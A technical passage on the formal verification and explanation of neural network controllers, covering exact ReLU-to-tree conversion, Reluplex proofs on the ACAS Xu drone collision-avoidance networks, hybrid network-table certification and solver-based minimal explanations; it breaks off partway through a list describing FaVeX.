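The idea of an exact tree is older than this method. Aytekin's 2022 paper *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* claims that a decision tree can represent any neural network without approximation. The claim is correct for ReLU networks. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) states as a theorem that every feedforward ReLU network has a tree, with a linear formula at each leaf, that gives the same output for every input. The paper presents this as a formal proof of Aytekin's observations and adds that finding and storing all the regions remains a challenge.

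Aytekin's claim also covers other activation functions. But if the activation function is a smooth curve, the borders between actions are generally curved too. An exact tree would need infinitely many branches to reproduce them with straight cuts, so nobody could build it.

Even for ReLU networks, saying that neural networks "are" decision trees suggests too much. The network and the tree compute the same function, but one can be far smaller than the other. In the example with 1,024 changes of action, the network has 20 units and the tree has at least 1,025 leaves. In the opposite direction, Kumano and Akutsu show that any random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer, has an equivalent network of depth three whose number of nodes grows only linearly with the size of the forest. It would be just as accurate to say that decision trees are neural networks, and that translation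 is feasible for large models.

Translating a tree into neural network operations is also useful for training the tree. *Differentiable Decision Tree via "ReLU+Argmin" Reformulation* (Mao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) rewrites an oblique tree exactly, using ReLUs and an operation that picks the smallest value. This allows gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, to adjust all the tree's tests together. The result is still a tree with yes-or-no tests.

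### An exact tree can be unreadable

Rudin's objection that a surrogate is wrong on some inputs does not apply to an exact tree, but for most networks such a tree would still be a poor explanation. Each test adds up all the inputs with different weights. An invented CartPole test might be

0.8 × position − 1.3 × speed + 4.1 × angle + 0.6 × angular speed > 0.05

A person can check whether this test holds for a given state but will struggle to say what it means, because it adds metres to radians per second. In deeper layers, a test's weights also depend on which branch it is on, so a reader cannot learn what a test means once and recognise it elsewhere in the tree.

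Paths can also be long. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) describes a similar conversion in which a network with *n* units becomes a tree of depth *n*, with one path for each on-off combination. The explanation of one decision by a 64-unit network could therefore consist of 64 weighted sums. It would be correct, and a solver could probably remove some conditions without changing the outcome, but few people would learn much from it.

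Plots help when there are few inputs. Chang and colleagues plot the leaves of their MountainCar trees over position and velocity, and the regions become more complicated as the networks get deeper. For more inputs, *Towards formal explainability*, a thesis from Dortmund on exact conversion, draws two-dimensional slices, which vary two inputs and hold the others fixed. Each slice shows the network's real decision boundaries, but with four inputs there are six pairs to plot and endless settings for the remaining two, so a fault can easily lie outside every slice anyone looks at.

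There is some evidence that people find small trees easier to use. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, 2023) reports that end users rated control trees easier to simulate mentally, quicker to validate and more interpretable than neural networks. But those trees were sparse and designed to be readable, so the finding gives no reason to expect the same of a tree with thousands of leaves that a program derived from a network.

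Long paths and weighted sums make an exact tree hard for a person to read, but a verification program can process them without difficulty. An exact tree is therefore most useful as an intermediate form for a solver. An engineer who wants to understand the controller may learn more from a short surrogate, even though it is sometimes wrong.

### Making the tree smaller

Recent methods shrink the tree in several ways, but most lose part of the guarantee. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) calls a complete conversion intractable for practical applications. Its algorithm, RENTT, runs the network on a data set, records which combinations of active units occur, and builds only the branches for those combinations. On these branches, the tree computes exactly what the network does.

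This approach works well for explaining decisions about cases in the data, but it cannot support a proof about all inputs. Suppose the toy car's data came from motorways and contained no slow car close to an obstacle. Both hidden units are active only when *d* < 20 and *d* > 2*v*, so the tree would have no branch for that combination, in which the network accelerates towards an obstacle 12 metres away. The conversion program of Chang and colleagues would include the branch, because it uses a linear program to check whether such inputs are possible, regardless of whether they occur in any data set.

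Pruning makes a tree smaller by changing what it does. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) prunes controllers for Markov decision processes, which are models that give the probability of each next state after each action. These controllers do not come from neural networks, but the same procedure would work for any tree if such a model were available:

1. Find every test that has leaves on both branches.
2. For each one, make a copy of the tree in which a single leaf replaces the test. A weighted vote decides the leaf's action.
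3. Run a model checker on each copy to calculate how well the controller performs.
4. Keep the best copy if its performance is within ε of the optimum, and start again. Stop when no copy meets this condition.

Suppose the best controller reaches its goal with probability 0.95 and ε is 0.01. The program can keep removing tests as long as the probability stays at or above 0.94. Earlier pruning could remove a test only if the smaller tree still represented the original controller exactly. The new method can remove tests that are needed to copy the controller exactly but hardly affect its performance. It needs many runs of the model checker, which according to the paper is worthwhile when the aim is the smallest possible tree.

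The guarantee concerns average performance in the model, and the pruned tree may choose different actions from the original in some states. A proof that the original never enters a dangerous state would not apply to the pruned tree, so engineers would have to verify the pruned tree separately and install it as the controller.

Designers can also fix the tree's size before training. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trains a policy for maintaining bridges as a soft tree inside a neural network, with one unit for each test. A tree of depth three has seven tests and at most eight leaves. After training, the method converts the soft tree into an oblique tree with yes-or-no tests and simplifies it, for example by merging two neighbouring leaves with the same action.

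Merging those leaves does not change the policy, but freezing the tree can, because a soft tree may mix the recommendations of several leaves while the frozen tree follows a single path. Testing and verification should therefore use the frozen tree. That tree is readable only if its inputs are understandable. The paper notes that when other network layers come before the tree, the tests at its nodes refer to hidden features, and engineers need a separate technique to find out what those features mean.

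## Formal properties proved on the network itself: ACAS Xu

A solver can also analyse a network directly, without a decision tree in between. Its proofs then hold for the installed network, apart from rounding errors. The standard test case for such proofs is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

### A table compressed into 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that alerts pilots to a possible collision. ACAS X is a newer family of systems for the same purpose, and ACAS Xu is the version for drones. Every second it selects one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong one (3 degrees per second). The choice depends on seven quantities:

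- the distance ρ to the other aircraft, known as the intruder;
- the angle θ at which the intruder lies from the drone's heading;
- the intruder's own heading ψ relative to the drone's;
- the two speeds, *v*ₒ for the drone and *v*ᵢ for the intruder;
- the time τ until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically;
- the previous advisory.

Engineers computed the advisories in advance from a probabilistic model of encounters and stored the results in a table that gives a score for each advisory at every point on a grid of situations. According to *Reluplex*, the 2017 paper by Guy Katz and four colleagues at Stanford, the table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which may be more than certified aircraft hardware has.

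Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the costs, with one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and five outputs. Each output is the score for one advisory, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 13,305 weights and constants, so the whole set takes up about 2.4 megabytes at four bytes per number.

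Here the network imitates a symbolic model, rather than the other way round. Engineers can therefore compare the network with the table at every grid point, which they could not do for a network that recognises pedestrians. Pagetti (2022), who works on certifying such systems, calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" for this reason. But the network also produces outputs between the grid points. Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the Stanford researchers consider such testing insufficient for the networks.

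### Two of the ten properties

The Stanford researchers wrote ten properties for the networks. One of them, φ₃, requires that the output is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the formula is:

for all inputs, if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, *v*ₒ ≥ 980 and *v*ᵢ ≥ 960, then *y*(clear) > min(*y*(weak left), *y*(weak right), *y*(strong left), *y*(strong right))

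Here *y* is the score of an advisory. A violation is an input in this region for which "clear of conflict" scores no higher than each of the other four advisories, which adds four linear inequalities to the constraints.

Another property, φ₈, concerns only the network for a previous advisory of "weak left" and a τ of 100 seconds. The intruder is behind the drone on the right and flying in roughly the same direction. With so much time before the aircraft reach the same altitude, the drone should either continue its weak left turn or stop turning:

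for all inputs, if 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1 and both speeds are between 600 and 1,200, then *y*(clear) or *y*(weak left) is the lowest score

The network violates φ₈ if one of the other three advisories has the lowest score. An engineer can check this with three searches, one for each of those advisories.

### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations in which variables have upper and lower bounds. Simplex starts from values that satisfy the equations but may violate the bounds. It repeatedly picks a variable outside its bounds and moves it back, adjusting others to keep the equations true. The search ends when every variable is within its bounds, or when one is outside its bounds and no permitted change can move it toward them, which means there is no solution.

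A ReLU is not linear, so Reluplex gives each unit two variables, *b* for the weighted sum that goes in and *f* for the value that comes out. It temporarily allows *f* to differ from max(0, *b*) and treats any difference as another thing to repair, by changing either *b* or *f*. After repairing the same unit five times, it splits the search into two cases, *b* ≤ 0 and *b* ≥ 0.

Suppose an engineer asks whether the toy car's network can output 1 or more when the obstacle is at most 12 metres away. The second unit's weighted sum, 20 − *d*, is then at least 8, so this unit is always active and *f*₂ = 20 − *d*. The first unit's weighted sum can be positive or negative but never exceeds 12, so *f*₁ is at most 12 as well. The remaining constraints are:

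- *a* = *f*₁ + *d* − 20, with *a* ≥ 1;
- *b*₁ = *d* − 2*v*;
- *f*₁ = max(0, *b*₁).

The solver first satisfies the two linear equations and the bounds, for instance with *d* = 9, *v* = 0 and *f*₁ = 12, which gives *a* = 1. But *b*₁ is 9, which doesn't match *f*₁, so the solver must repair the unit. Raising *b*₁ to 12 also raises *d* to 12 and *a* to 4, which satisfies every constraint. The solver has found the stationary car 12 metres from an obstacle without splitting.

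A different repair would have started a loop. If the solver lowers *f*₁ to 9 and keeps *a* at 1, *d* has to rise to 12, and *b*₁ is then 12 while *f*₁ is 9. Raising *f*₁ to 12 brings *d* back to 9, where the search began. The limit of five repairs stops such loops. After the split, the case *b*₁ ≤ 0 has no solution, because *f*₁ is 0 and *a* is at most −8. The case *b*₁ ≥ 0 has several, including *d* = 10.5 and *v* = 0.

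If the limit is 10 metres, the bounds alone rule out a violation, since *f*₁ and *d* are both at most 10 and *a* is therefore at most 0. Tight bounds also helped on the real networks. The Stanford researchers often found that after splitting about 10% of the units, the bounds determined whether each of the others was active.

No known method can be fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. Finding one, however, is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a logic problem for which most computer scientists believe no fast general method exists. In 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause looks like "*p* or not-*q* or *r*". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

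*y* = 1 − ReLU(1 − (*p* + (1 − *q*) + *r*))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three conditions holds and 0 otherwise. A network can evaluate *n* clauses this way and add up the results. Its output can equal *n* exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

The argument also needs constraints that force each input to be 0 or 1, or very close to one of them. The construction in the paper does not exclude values such as 0.5. A simple fix is to require *x* − 2·ReLU(*x* − ½) = 0, which, for *x* between 0 and 1, holds only at 0 and 1.

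### What Reluplex proved

The table shows the results for all ten properties. The hours are totals over the networks tested and leave out runs that timed out.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁: distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| φ₂: same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
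| φ₃: intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | proved | 7.8 |
| φ₄: slower intruder ahead, flying away: never "clear" | 42 | proved | 3.5 |
| φ₅: intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| φ₆: intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| φ₇: large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| φ₈: large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11 |
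| φ₉: intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| φ₁₀: distant intruder after "strong left": "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Reluplex proved 130 of 171 cases, each a single property checked on a single network, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five. The completed runs took about ten days in total. For φ₁, Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per proved network, whereas a solver that tried every on/off combination of 300 units would have to check 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

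Reluplex was compared with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each. It solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. Z3, the solver used to verify VIPER's trees, solved none, and the best of the other general-purpose solvers solved three.

Proof time depends heavily on the size of the input region. The region for φ₃ is narrow, and a proof took 11 minutes per network on average. The region for φ₇ covers almost every possible input, and Reluplex did not finish. Similarly, proving robustness at one test point took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 in the network's scaled inputs, but four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

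### Faster verifiers

Many later verifiers calculate bounds on the output instead of searching for a single violating input. For example, an engineer might want to prove that a network computing ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) stays below 1.5 for *x* between −1 and 1. The network's output is the absolute value of *x*, so it never exceeds 1.

The simplest method tracks a range for each unit. Both units have values between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it doesn't take into account that the two units are never active together.

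Splitting the input range solves the problem. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the second unit is 0 and the output is at most 1. In the other half of the range, the first unit is 0 and the output is again at most 1. In this procedure, called branch and bound, the verifier splits a region only if its bounds are inconclusive, and stops when it has proved the property for every part or found a violation.

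Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. Verifiers in the CROWN family bound each ReLU above and below with straight lines. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these cancels *x* and gives an upper bound of exactly 1 on ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), without splitting. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, describe how current tools combine such bounds with branching on the inputs or on individual ReLUs.

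Developers compare their tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, whose benchmarks include the ACAS Xu networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. All tools ran on hardware of equal cost, and teams had to fix their settings before the final test sets became public. This makes the results a fairer measure of speed than a developer's own experiments, but a high score doesn't show that a tool can prove the properties a particular aircraft needs.

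Verifiers now work on a wider range of networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are often used for images. But the main failures remain the same. Marzari and colleagues explain that an incomplete verifier may return "unknown", while a complete one may need exponentially many splits. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) say that direct verification of very large models, such as those that process language and images together, faces severe problems of scale and specification. They recommend proving properties of smaller components and the interfaces between them.

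### Whether the property is the right one

No one repaired the networks in response to the 35 refutations of φ₂. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so a drone that is already turning may continue to turn even when the intruder is far away. The Stanford researchers judged this acceptable, which means the property was too strict. The counterexample to φ₈ was a real fault, because the network's output differed from the table's, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

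A proved property can also be less useful than it sounds. In φ₃, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn that began immediately would move the drone only about 22 feet sideways in that time. A violation of φ₃ would still reveal a serious fault, but the proof does not cover the earlier moments when a turn could prevent a collision.

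Damour and colleagues (2021) object in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* that the ten properties are not explicitly linked to the collision avoidance standard and are not enough to certify the system.

Some violations also matter more than others. Marzari and colleagues propose grouping the outputs, so that a verifier can report that a network may confuse a stop sign with a yield sign but never with an ordinary speed limit sign. For ACAS Xu, an engineer could treat advising "weak left" instead of "strong left" as less serious than advising "clear of conflict". Like any other specification, the grouping depends on the engineer's judgement, as Marzari and colleagues acknowledge.

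### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower and a large network can require millions of steps. It checks the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. The Stanford researchers state that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness. The 130 results are therefore proofs only if rounding did not affect the search.

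The installed network also rounds its calculations. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can invalidate the results of even a verifier that is complete in theory. They found images that a network misclassified when run on a computer, although the verifier had declared that no such images existed within the permitted range.

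Engineers can allow for the network's rounding by proving a slightly stricter property than they need. For φ₁, they could prove that the score is at most 1,499 instead of 1,500, if they can also show that rounding changes it by less than 1. The code on board must compute nearly the same function as the verified network. Pagetti (2023), in *CertifAI*, describes a program that turns a trained network into C code for aircraft hardware, with outputs that match to about one part in a million. That difference was measured, so a proof would still need a worst-case bound.

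A verifier can also contain a bug. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network, but a report that no counterexample exists is much harder to check unless the verifier also outputs a proof. For the toy car at 10 metres, the proof would only need the bounds given earlier, which show that *a* is at most 0 and so contradict *a* ≥ 1. A longer proof contains one such contradiction for every case that the solver split off. A separate program can check each contradiction by multiplying and adding exact fractions, and it can be far smaller than the verifier. Urban and Miné describe the same idea in proof assistants, which check every proof with a small trusted core. In 2017 the Stanford researchers listed checkable proofs as future work, and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can now produce them. Checking the proof guards against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but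 not against rounding errors in the installed network.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each of the ten properties concerns a single output. A one-minute encounter involves 60 decisions, and each new advisory changes which of the 45 networks makes the next decision. A series of individually reasonable turns could still lead to a collision. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues) lists the cumulative effect of these decisions among the main difficulties.

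In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer, who had earlier co-written *Reluplex*, analyzed whole encounters. They used network verifiers to find which advisories a network could output in each small region of situations. From these advisories and limits on how the aircraft can move, they calculated which situations could follow, and repeated this to see whether any path led to a collision. They proved some simplified systems safe, but when they allowed the aircraft to move more freely, some encounters became potentially unsafe.

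The original ACAS Xu networks did worse. Researchers who analysed them over whole encounters found cases that end in a collision, even with perfect sensors and an intruder that only flies straight. This doesn't contradict the 2017 proofs, because none of the ten properties requires the aircraft to stay apart.

A claim that two aircraft never collide also needs a condition on their starting positions, because no advisory can prevent a collision if they are already too close and flying head-on at the same altitude.

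In another approach, engineers first prove, for a model of the flight, that any controller that takes only actions from a permitted set avoids collisions indefinitely. A network verifier then only has to prove that the network never leaves this set. This is again a property of single outputs, so the verifier does not have to follow the aircraft step by step. However, the permitted set usually has curved borders, so the verifier has to handle nonlinear inequalities as well as linear ones.

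Checking single outputs can still reveal a fault that matters in an encounter. Cofer (2023) reports that a study using Marabou on another collision avoidance network found that the aircraft failed to turn away from an approaching intruder at the minimum distance.

### Using the networks only where they match the table

Damour and colleagues take the table itself as the specification. Their hybrid system uses a network wherever they have proved that it agrees with the table, and part of the original table everywhere else. They build it as follows:

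1. They cut the space of situations into boxes, with the table's grid points at the corners.
2. For each box, they list the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. A verifier determines which advisories the network can output anywhere in the box. The box passes if all of these are on the list.
4. They store the boxes that fail, together with the part of the table that covers them.
5. In flight, a conventional program finds the box for the current situation and selects the network or the table.

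If the table gives "clear of conflict" at some corners of a box and "weak left" at the others, the network may output either advisory inside the box. The box fails if the network could output any other advisory, such as "strong right", at even one point. In 87% of boxes the table gives only one advisory, so these boxes pass only if the network gives that advisory throughout.

The verification covered 304,000 boxes. Damour and colleagues first ran DeepPoly, a fast verifier based on bounds, which took about 15 minutes for each network design. They then ran two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, on the boxes DeepPoly could not settle, which took another 48 to 63 hours. The hard boxes were mostly those where the drone has to turn, because several advisories have similar costs there.

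Damour and colleagues also trained new networks and deliberately let them overfit, since the training examples were the whole table. Overfitting is normally a fault because a network that memorises its examples may do badly on others. Average accuracy was again a poor guide, because 95% of the table's advisories beyond 10,000 feet are "clear of conflict", compared with only 15% below 5,000 feet, and accuracy fell as the distance decreased.

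The failed boxes require little memory. At 24 bytes per box, they take up 974 kilobytes for the original network design and about 4 kilobytes for each of the two new designs. This implies roughly 40,000 failed boxes for the original and 170 for each new design.

Pagetti's later figures, from the same research group, are less favourable. They compare differently trained networks, including one trained on adversarial examples (inputs chosen to cause errors) and one made with DEEL-LIP, a software library that limits how quickly a network's output can change. Both speeds also vary in the larger set of boxes.

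| Network | Passed, of 304,000 boxes | Time | Passed, of about 36.8 million boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 84% | 5 days | – | over a year |
| Adversarial training | 94% | 17 hours | 93.4% | 29 days |
| DEEL-LIP | 92% | 26 minutes | 92.9% | 3 days |

The DEEL-LIP network was more than 250 times as fast to verify as the original and matched the table in more boxes. The training method can therefore matter as much for verification as the choice of verifier.

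If 6.6% of the 36.8 million boxes in the larger set fail, about 2.4 million would need the fallback table. By the same reckoning, a box with five dimensions takes up 40 bytes, so the failed boxes would need nearly 100 megabytes. This is far more than the networks themselves take up, but still much less than the full table.

Damour and colleagues built their own hybrid only for fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second and for aircraft with no vertical separation. They say these speeds are the worst case most of the time, but this is not a proof for every speed.

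Where its proofs apply, the hybrid always gives an advisory that the table gives at a corner of the same box. Near a border between advisories, it may still turn earlier or later than the original system and so follow a different flight path. Damour and colleagues therefore also compare the two systems in simulated encounters. Verifying the network is only one part of their assurance case (also called a safety case), which has 120 elements. A follow-up paper, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, turns such arguments into patterns for a future aviation standard.

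## Explanations proved with a solver

Engineers wrote the ACAS Xu properties in advance, and each covers a whole class of situations. After a single decision, a pilot or a doctor may want to know which parts of the input were enough to produce that output. A surrogate can suggest an answer, but, as Rudin objects, that answer may be wrong for the particular case. A verifier can prove that the values of a few input features guarantee the network's output, whatever values the other features take.

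### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Let *f* be a network that assigns the class *c* to an input *v* with features *v*₁ to *v*ₙ. An abductive explanation is a set *S* of features that meets two conditions:

- for every input *x* in range, if *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for each feature *i* in *S*, then *f*(*x*) = *c*;
- removing any feature from *S* breaks the first condition.

*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) gives this definition for features that each have a lower and an upper limit. The name comes from abduction, which in logic means reasoning from an observation back to a condition that would guarantee it, as Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues explain in their survey *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*.

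A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features such that changing only those features of *v* can change its class. No smaller part of the set would be enough. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, describe abductive explanations as answers to "Why?" and contrastive ones as answers to "Why not?".

The table gives both kinds for four decisions of the toy car's network.

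| Distance and speed | Decision | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m, 15 m/s | do not accelerate | distance | distance |
| 8 m, 30 m/s | do not accelerate | distance; speed | distance and speed together |
| 50 m, 10 m/s | accelerate | distance and speed together | distance; speed |
| 12 m, 0 m/s | accelerate | distance and speed together | distance; speed |

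At a distance of 8 metres and a speed of 30 metres per second, the network's decision not to accelerate has two abductive explanations. The network never accelerates at 8 metres, whatever the speed, and it never accelerates at 30 metres per second, whatever the distance. Changing the decision therefore requires changing both the distance and the speed.

Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation of the same decision. Otherwise, changing the contrastive features could change the output while all the abductive features stayed fixed, and fixing those features guarantees the same output. Programs use this link to derive one kind of explanation from the other.

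### The deletion algorithm

The usual way to find an abductive explanation is to free one feature at a time:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value in its range.
3. Run a verifier to find out whether the output can now change.
4. If the output cannot change, leave the feature free. If it can, fix the feature again and put it in the explanation.
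5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining feature.

The explanation for the car at 8 metres and 30 metres per second depends on which input the program frees first. If it starts with distance, the verifier proves that the car cannot accelerate at this speed, whatever the distance, so distance stays free. Freeing speed as well would allow acceleration, so the explanation is the speed alone. If the program starts with speed, the explanation is the distance alone.

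One pass over the features is enough, because a feature that fails the check would fail it again later. It fails because some combination of values for the free features changes the output, and that combination is still possible when more features are free.

The result is minimal but not always the smallest possible. For example, if the rule is "*x*₁, or both *x*₂ and *x*₃" and all three are true, a program that frees *x*₁ first ends with *x*₂ and *x*₃, although *x*₁ alone would have been enough.

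### Unnecessary tests on a tree's path

The path through a decision tree, which people usually read as the explanation of its output, guarantees that output but can contain unnecessary tests. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives the example of a tree for "*x*₁ or *x*₂" that tests *x*₁ first. The input *x*₁ = 0, *x*₂ = 1 goes through both tests and gets the output 1. But *x*₂ = 1 is enough by itself, because the output would also be 1 if *x*₁ were 1.

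The toy car's three-leaf tree has the same redundancy. Its last rule is "if *d* ≥ 20 and *v* ≥ 20, do not accelerate". The condition on distance is unnecessary because the tree doesn't accelerate below 20 metres either.

The excess can be much larger. For the function "*x*₁ and *x*₂, or *x*₃ and *x*₄", standard learning programs produce a tree that tests all four features when the input is 1, 0, 1, 1, although the last two are enough to guarantee the output. If the function has *n* features in such pairs, a path can test all *n* when two would explain the output. Pruning doesn't help, since every test in the tree is necessary for some input.

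Izza and colleagues measured this redundancy in trees that two widely used programs learned from public data sets. Most of the trees had redundant paths, and for many data sets most paths were redundant. In some trees, these paths covered as much as 98% of the input space. The 2022 paper reports the same problem in trees from textbooks and in trees that were provably optimal for their size. It also proves that only a very restricted class of functions has trees with no redundancy.

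Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. They point out that an unnecessary condition in an explanation could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. This is a good reason not to show users the raw path, but a weaker argument against trees, because a program can shorten the path in negligible time.

To decide whether a feature can be dropped, the program checks only the leaves with a different output. The feature can be dropped if each of these leaves still conflicts with at least one feature that remains fixed. In the four-feature example, every leaf with output 0 requires either *x*₃ = 0 or *x*₄ = 0. Fixing both at 1 rules out all of these leaves, so *x*₁ and *x*₂ can be dropped. The work of checking a path grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

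A neural network has no such list of leaves, and an exact tree that provides one may be far too large. The deletion algorithm therefore has to run a network verifier such as Reluplex once for each feature.

### VeriX and bounded changes

For images, requiring the output to stay the same for any values of the pixels outside the explanation is too strict. If 700 of the 784 pixels in a picture of a 3 could take any value, they could show an 8, so the explanation would have to include almost every pixel.

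*VeriX* (2022) therefore limits how far the free features can move. It requires the output to stay the same for every input in which the features in *S* keep their values and each other feature changes by at most ε. The size of the explanation now depends on ε. Take the toy car at 50 metres and 10 metres per second:

- If the free features can take any value in range, the explanation needs both distance and speed.
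- If they can change by at most 12, either distance or speed is enough.
- If they can change by at most 5, the explanation is empty, because no such change alters the decision.

An empty explanation means that the network is robust at this point for this ε, not that it ignores its inputs.

VeriX uses the deletion algorithm and orders the pixels by how sensitive the output is to each. The experiments covered networks that classify handwritten digits and traffic signs, and one that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from a camera image. Because the position estimate is a number instead of a class, the guarantee is that it stays within a set margin. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) reports that VeriX gave more compact explanations of digits and signs than Anchors and LIME, two popular methods that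 rely on sampling and provide no proof.

Its successor, VeriX+, produces smaller explanations in less time (*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, 2024). One improvement is to free many pixels at once and halve the group if the check fails. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) compared the old and new strategies using the same verifier on networks of only 20 hidden units. For digits, testing pixels in groups cut the average time from 183 to 65 seconds.

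The order of the pixels mattered even more for traffic signs. Explanations averaged 737 pixels with VeriX's order and 357 with VeriX+'s. Both sets of pixels guarantee the output, so a large explanation may result from an unlucky order rather than from how the network works.

### Merging units to make the network smaller

Truly minimal explanations have been practical only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLUs, according to De Palma and colleagues. Recent methods are meant to handle larger networks by making each check easier, reusing earlier work or computing a different kind of explanation.

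In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) shrink the network by merging hidden units that behave alike. For each output, their program computes a range that is certain to contain the original network's value. If the chosen class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, the explanation also holds for the original network.

One example is a network with three inputs, each between 0 and 1. For the input (0, 1, 1), it gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46.

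| Fixed inputs | Hidden units | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | Class 2 guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second and third | all separate | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | yes |
| second and third | all three merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | yes |
| third only | all three merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | undecided |
| third only | two merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | yes |

When the ranges overlap, the program takes an input that seems to change the class and runs the original network on it. If the class changes, the feature belongs in the explanation. Otherwise, the program splits some of the merged units and tries again. With enough time, it finds the same explanation as the deletion algorithm on the full network.

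The table compares average times over 100 images. The last column gives the share of Anchors explanations that guaranteed the output within the permitted changes.

| Images | Full network | With merging | Anchors: guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.5 minutes | 2 minutes | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 31 minutes | 20 minutes | 3% |
| Traffic signs | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours | 17% |

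Anchors took about a second or less per image. It aims only for a high probability that the output stays the same, so the test it failed was stricter than its design goal. Still, a user who treated its explanations as guarantees would usually be wrong.

Merging helps most when time is short. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, explanations from the merged network averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the full network. Both programs stopped before they had tried to free every pixel, so neither average is the size of a minimal explanation.

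*FAME* (2026) also uses bounds on the outputs instead of exact answers. It reports the first such explanations for a ResNet, a deep image network, on CIFAR-10, and measures how far its explanations could be from minimal in the worst case.

### When the verifier runs out of time

When a verifier reaches its time limit, it has neither proved that a pixel is irrelevant nor found a case where the output changes. Earlier programs then fixed the pixel and added it to the explanation. The guarantee remains correct, but the user cannot tell which pixels in the explanation matter and which were too hard to check.

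De Palma and colleagues instead sort the features into three groups. Invariants are features the verifier has proved irrelevant. Counterfactuals are features it has found can change the output. The rest are unknowns, which the program leaves free to vary during later checks.

In one example, a network classifies breast tumours from nine measurements. The older procedure proves that the first five are irrelevant and finds that the sixth can change the output. It then proves the eighth irrelevant but runs out of time on the seventh and ninth, so the explanation contains the sixth, seventh and ninth. The new procedure records the seventh as unknown and lets it vary. The verifier then finds output changes involving the eighth and the ninth. The resulting explanation is larger, with four measurements, but it shows that only the seventh is uncertain.

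Their program, FaVeX, also speeds up the checks in three ways:

- It tests features in groups, but switches to one at a time after the first failure for a single feature.
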